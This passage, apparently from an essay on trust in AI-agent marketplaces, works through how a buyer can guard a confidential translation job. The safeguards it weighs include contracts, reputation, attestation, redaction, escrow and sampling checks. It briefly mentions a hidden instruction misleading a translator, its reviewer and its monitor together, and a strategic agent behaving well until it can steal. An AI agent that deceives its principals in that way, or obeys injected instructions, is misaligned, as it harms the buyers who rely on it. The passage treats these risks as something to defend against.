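Hu and Rong conclude that no single mechanism is enough and recommend combining several. Suppose a buyer relies on a contract, a reputation score and the translator's wish for future business, and each fails to protect the buyer 10 per cent of the time. If they fail independently, all three fail in 0.1 per cent of cases (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

But all three may depend on the translator's identity. If that identity is forged 5 per cent of the time, the buyer may have a contract with a person who does not exist, a score that belongs to someone else, and a counterparty that plans to disappear. The chance that all three fail is then at least 5 per cent, or 50 times the earlier figure. A fourth layer that depends on the same identity cannot bring that chance below 5 per cent, but halving the rate of forgery would roughly halve it.

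The table shows how much each ground or safeguard depends on a lasting identity linked to an accountable party.

| Ground or safeguard | What identity must provide | What happens if the identity is false |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | A person or company that a court can reach | The buyer has nobody to sue |
| Norm | Someone for others to blame, unless the agent follows the norm without pressure | Disapproval has no effect on the principal |
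| Reputation | The same name over time | The record describes someone else |
| Promise of future business | The same name over time | The cheat returns as a newcomer |
| Stake | Little, if it covers a single job | The deposit can still be forfeited |
| Attestation | A genuine chip, but not a known principal | The buyer can still check the program |
| Proof of a computation | Nothing about the principal | The proof remains valid |
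| Limit on what the buyer sends | Nothing | The limit still holds |

Separate limits for each counterparty are an exception to the last row. If a buyer risks no more than $100 on any new agent, one attacker posing as 50 agents can put $5,000 at risk.

Layers can also share a weakness other than identity. If the same model runs the translator, the agent that reviews its work and the agent that monitors them, one hidden instruction might mislead all three. Different models help only if they reach their conclusions separately. Reid and colleagues cite research in which adding one persuasive adversary to a debate among agents lowered the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points.

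Kroehl offers an example of how hard it is to make checks independent. MolTrust's protocol is meant to show that a rule has broad support among the businesses that rely on it. It requires all five of the following:

- A minimum time has passed since the thresholds were set.
- Enough separate parties have adopted the rule.
- They belong to enough independent groups.
- No party has too large a share of the votes.
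- No group has too large a share of the total.

Kroehl argues that it is much harder to meet all five conditions dishonestly than to inflate a single number. That is probably true, but every condition except the waiting period depends on knowing which parties are independent. An attacker who could disguise many of its own accounts as separate groups would defeat those four conditions at once. To prevent this, the protocol looks for groups in the pattern of endorsements between parties, so the strength of the check depends on how well it detects them.

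Kroehl also warns that whoever measures such conditions can become a new central authority. The proposed solution is to publish the data so that anyone can repeat the calculation. This removes the need to trust whoever does the calculation, but the data must still be accurate.

### When one ground weakens another

Grounds for trust can also interact by changing how people behave. In *More Order with Less Law* (2001), the economists Iris Bohnet, Bruno Frey and Steffen Huck studied agreements in which one person must commit before knowing whether the other will perform. Their model predicted that people would keep their agreements more often when legal enforcement was weak or strong than when it was in between. A laboratory experiment with human participants supported the prediction.

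The earlier sale, where an honest deal is worth 3 to each side and no trade is worth 1, illustrates the reasoning.

| Chance of a remedy | Buyer's payoff from dealing with a certain cheat | Seller's payoff from cheating | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4 | 4.4 | Buyers deal only with sellers they have reason to trust |
| 60% | 1.2 | 3.2 | Buyers deal with anyone, and cheats earn more than honest sellers |
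| 90% | 1.8 | 2.3 | Honesty pays best |

If a cheated buyer has a 20 per cent chance of a remedy, it would rather walk away than deal with a known cheat. It therefore has a strong reason to check whom it is dealing with, and sellers that can show they are honest get the work. If the chance is 60 per cent, the buyer does better by trading than by walking away, even when it expects to be cheated. It then has less reason to check, and honest sellers lose their advantage. Economists call this "crowding out" because the legal protection displaces the trustworthiness that buyers would otherwise have rewarded.

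In the earlier example, a contract that depended on five conditions gave a 59 per cent chance of a remedy, which is in the range where crowding out occurs. Adding an arbitration clause is therefore not a reason for a buyer to stop checking the translator.

The experiment tested people, who can become more or less willing to be honest with experience. An LLM agent may not change in that way, but principals could produce a similar effect by keeping the agents that earn the most. If cheating agents earned more, they would gradually replace honest ones.

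The legal scholar Lisa Bernstein's *Opting Out of the Legal System* (1992) describes how several grounds for trust strengthen one another among New York's diamond traders. The traders often make valuable deals orally and hand over stones on credit. Members of their club agree to take disputes to its arbitrators. A trader who loses and pays can usually keep the matter private. If the trader refuses to pay, the club publicises the default, and diamond exchanges in other countries learn of it.

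The arbitrators' decision gives other traders reliable information, and the threat of lost business gives the loser a reason to obey the decision. Many traders also belong to a close community where breaking one's word brings disgrace. So the agreement, the reputation and the norm each make the others more effective.

The club's rules all rely on the traders knowing one another, so they are not independent layers. A trader who defaults cannot easily return to the club with a new name and face. The rules would have much less force in an open ecosystem, where a principal can create a new agent in seconds.

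### Graduated authority and the translation job

*Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes giving agents more authority as they earn trust. An unfamiliar agent would face compulsory oversight and a cap on the value of each transaction, while one with a strong reputation could work with little intervention. For sensitive work, an agent would get access only for the length of the task, and sometimes a person would have to approve that access first. If an agent's reputation fell suddenly or its behaviour looked suspicious, the system would automatically cancel its permissions.

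This lets honest newcomers start small. But a strategic agent can behave well until it has enough freedom to steal something valuable. Hu and Rong's version is safer in this respect because a good reputation can help an agent get work, but the agent must still pass the essential checks.

Hu and Rong divide tasks into four tiers, from reading public information to making decisions on which lives depend. Handling the takeover document would belong in at least the second-highest tier, which covers actions with serious consequences. In that tier, an agent must provide strong evidence for each transaction, such as an attestation, and stakes or insurance must reflect the worst possible loss. These requirements may be too expensive for a $200 job, since a stake large enough to deter a leak could exceed $80,000.

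It may be easier to make the job less risky. *Intelligent AI Delegation* recommends dividing a task until someone can check each part, and notes that work requiring little sensitive information can more easily go to less trusted agents. The buyer could replace the companies' names and the price with placeholders before sending out the work, then restore them itself.

Suppose redaction takes $60 of staff time and cuts the harm a leak would cause from $20,000 to $2,000. Translating the document in-house would cost $600 and add no risk of a leak, since the staff already know the terms. A translator with attested hardware charges $100 extra and is a tenth as likely to leak the document. The table adds the expected loss from a leak to the cost of each option.

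| Option | Cost without a leak | Expected total if an ordinary translator leaks 1% of the time | Expected total if it leaks 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the whole document to one translator | $200 | $400 | $1,200 |
| Split it among four translators | $240 | $440 | $1,240 |
| Use a translator with attested hardware | $300 | $320 | $400 |
| Redact it first | $260 | $280 | $360 |
| Translate it in-house | $600 | $600 | $600 |

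The buyer doesn't know how likely a stranger is to leak the document, so the best option is one that remains acceptable over a wide range of leak probabilities. Sending the whole document is cheaper than translating it in-house only if the chance of a leak is below 2 per cent, while sending a redacted version is cheaper until that chance reaches 17 per cent.

Splitting the document does not reduce the expected loss here, because each quarter is assumed to cause a quarter of the harm and there are four translators who could leak. Splitting helps more when the parts are harmless separately. If a leak did damage only when a competitor had both the price and the target's name, the buyer could give these to different translators. If each translator had an independent 1 per cent risk of leaking, both would leak in only one job in 10,000. The risks would not be independent, however, if one bureau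 were running both translators under different names.

Even after redaction, a competitor might guess the target from its industry, its location or the timing of the deal. Removing too much could also make the text hard to translate correctly.

The buyer can then protect against bad work by keeping the $200 in escrow until they have checked a sample. If 4 of the document's 40 pages contain serious errors, checking 8 pages at random has about a 61 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. If only one page is wrong, the chance is 20 per cent. The buyer should therefore check every clause on which the deal depends and use random checks for the rest.

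Sending the document in batches lets the buyer stop partway. If a warning about the translator arrives after two batches of five pages, the other 30 pages are still private. Cancelling the translator's access after it had received the whole document would achieve little. *Intelligent AI Delegation* similarly lets software reassign failed work automatically when the failure is reversible, but requires the software to stop or call a person when the failure is not.

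The bureau may pass part of the work to another agent the buyer has never heard of. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes holding the bureau responsible for that agent's work and requiring signed evidence that the bureau checked the work. The buyer would still depend on the bureau to check properly and report honestly. For a sensitive document, forbidding subcontracting may be simpler.

The buyer should not send the document if its terms would be recognisable even after redaction and no attested translator is available, or if a leak would cause intolerable harm, even if a leak is unlikely. For a brochure that is already on the company's website, most of these precautions would waste money. The buyer can send the whole text to a stranger, put the fee in escrow and check the translation before publishing it.
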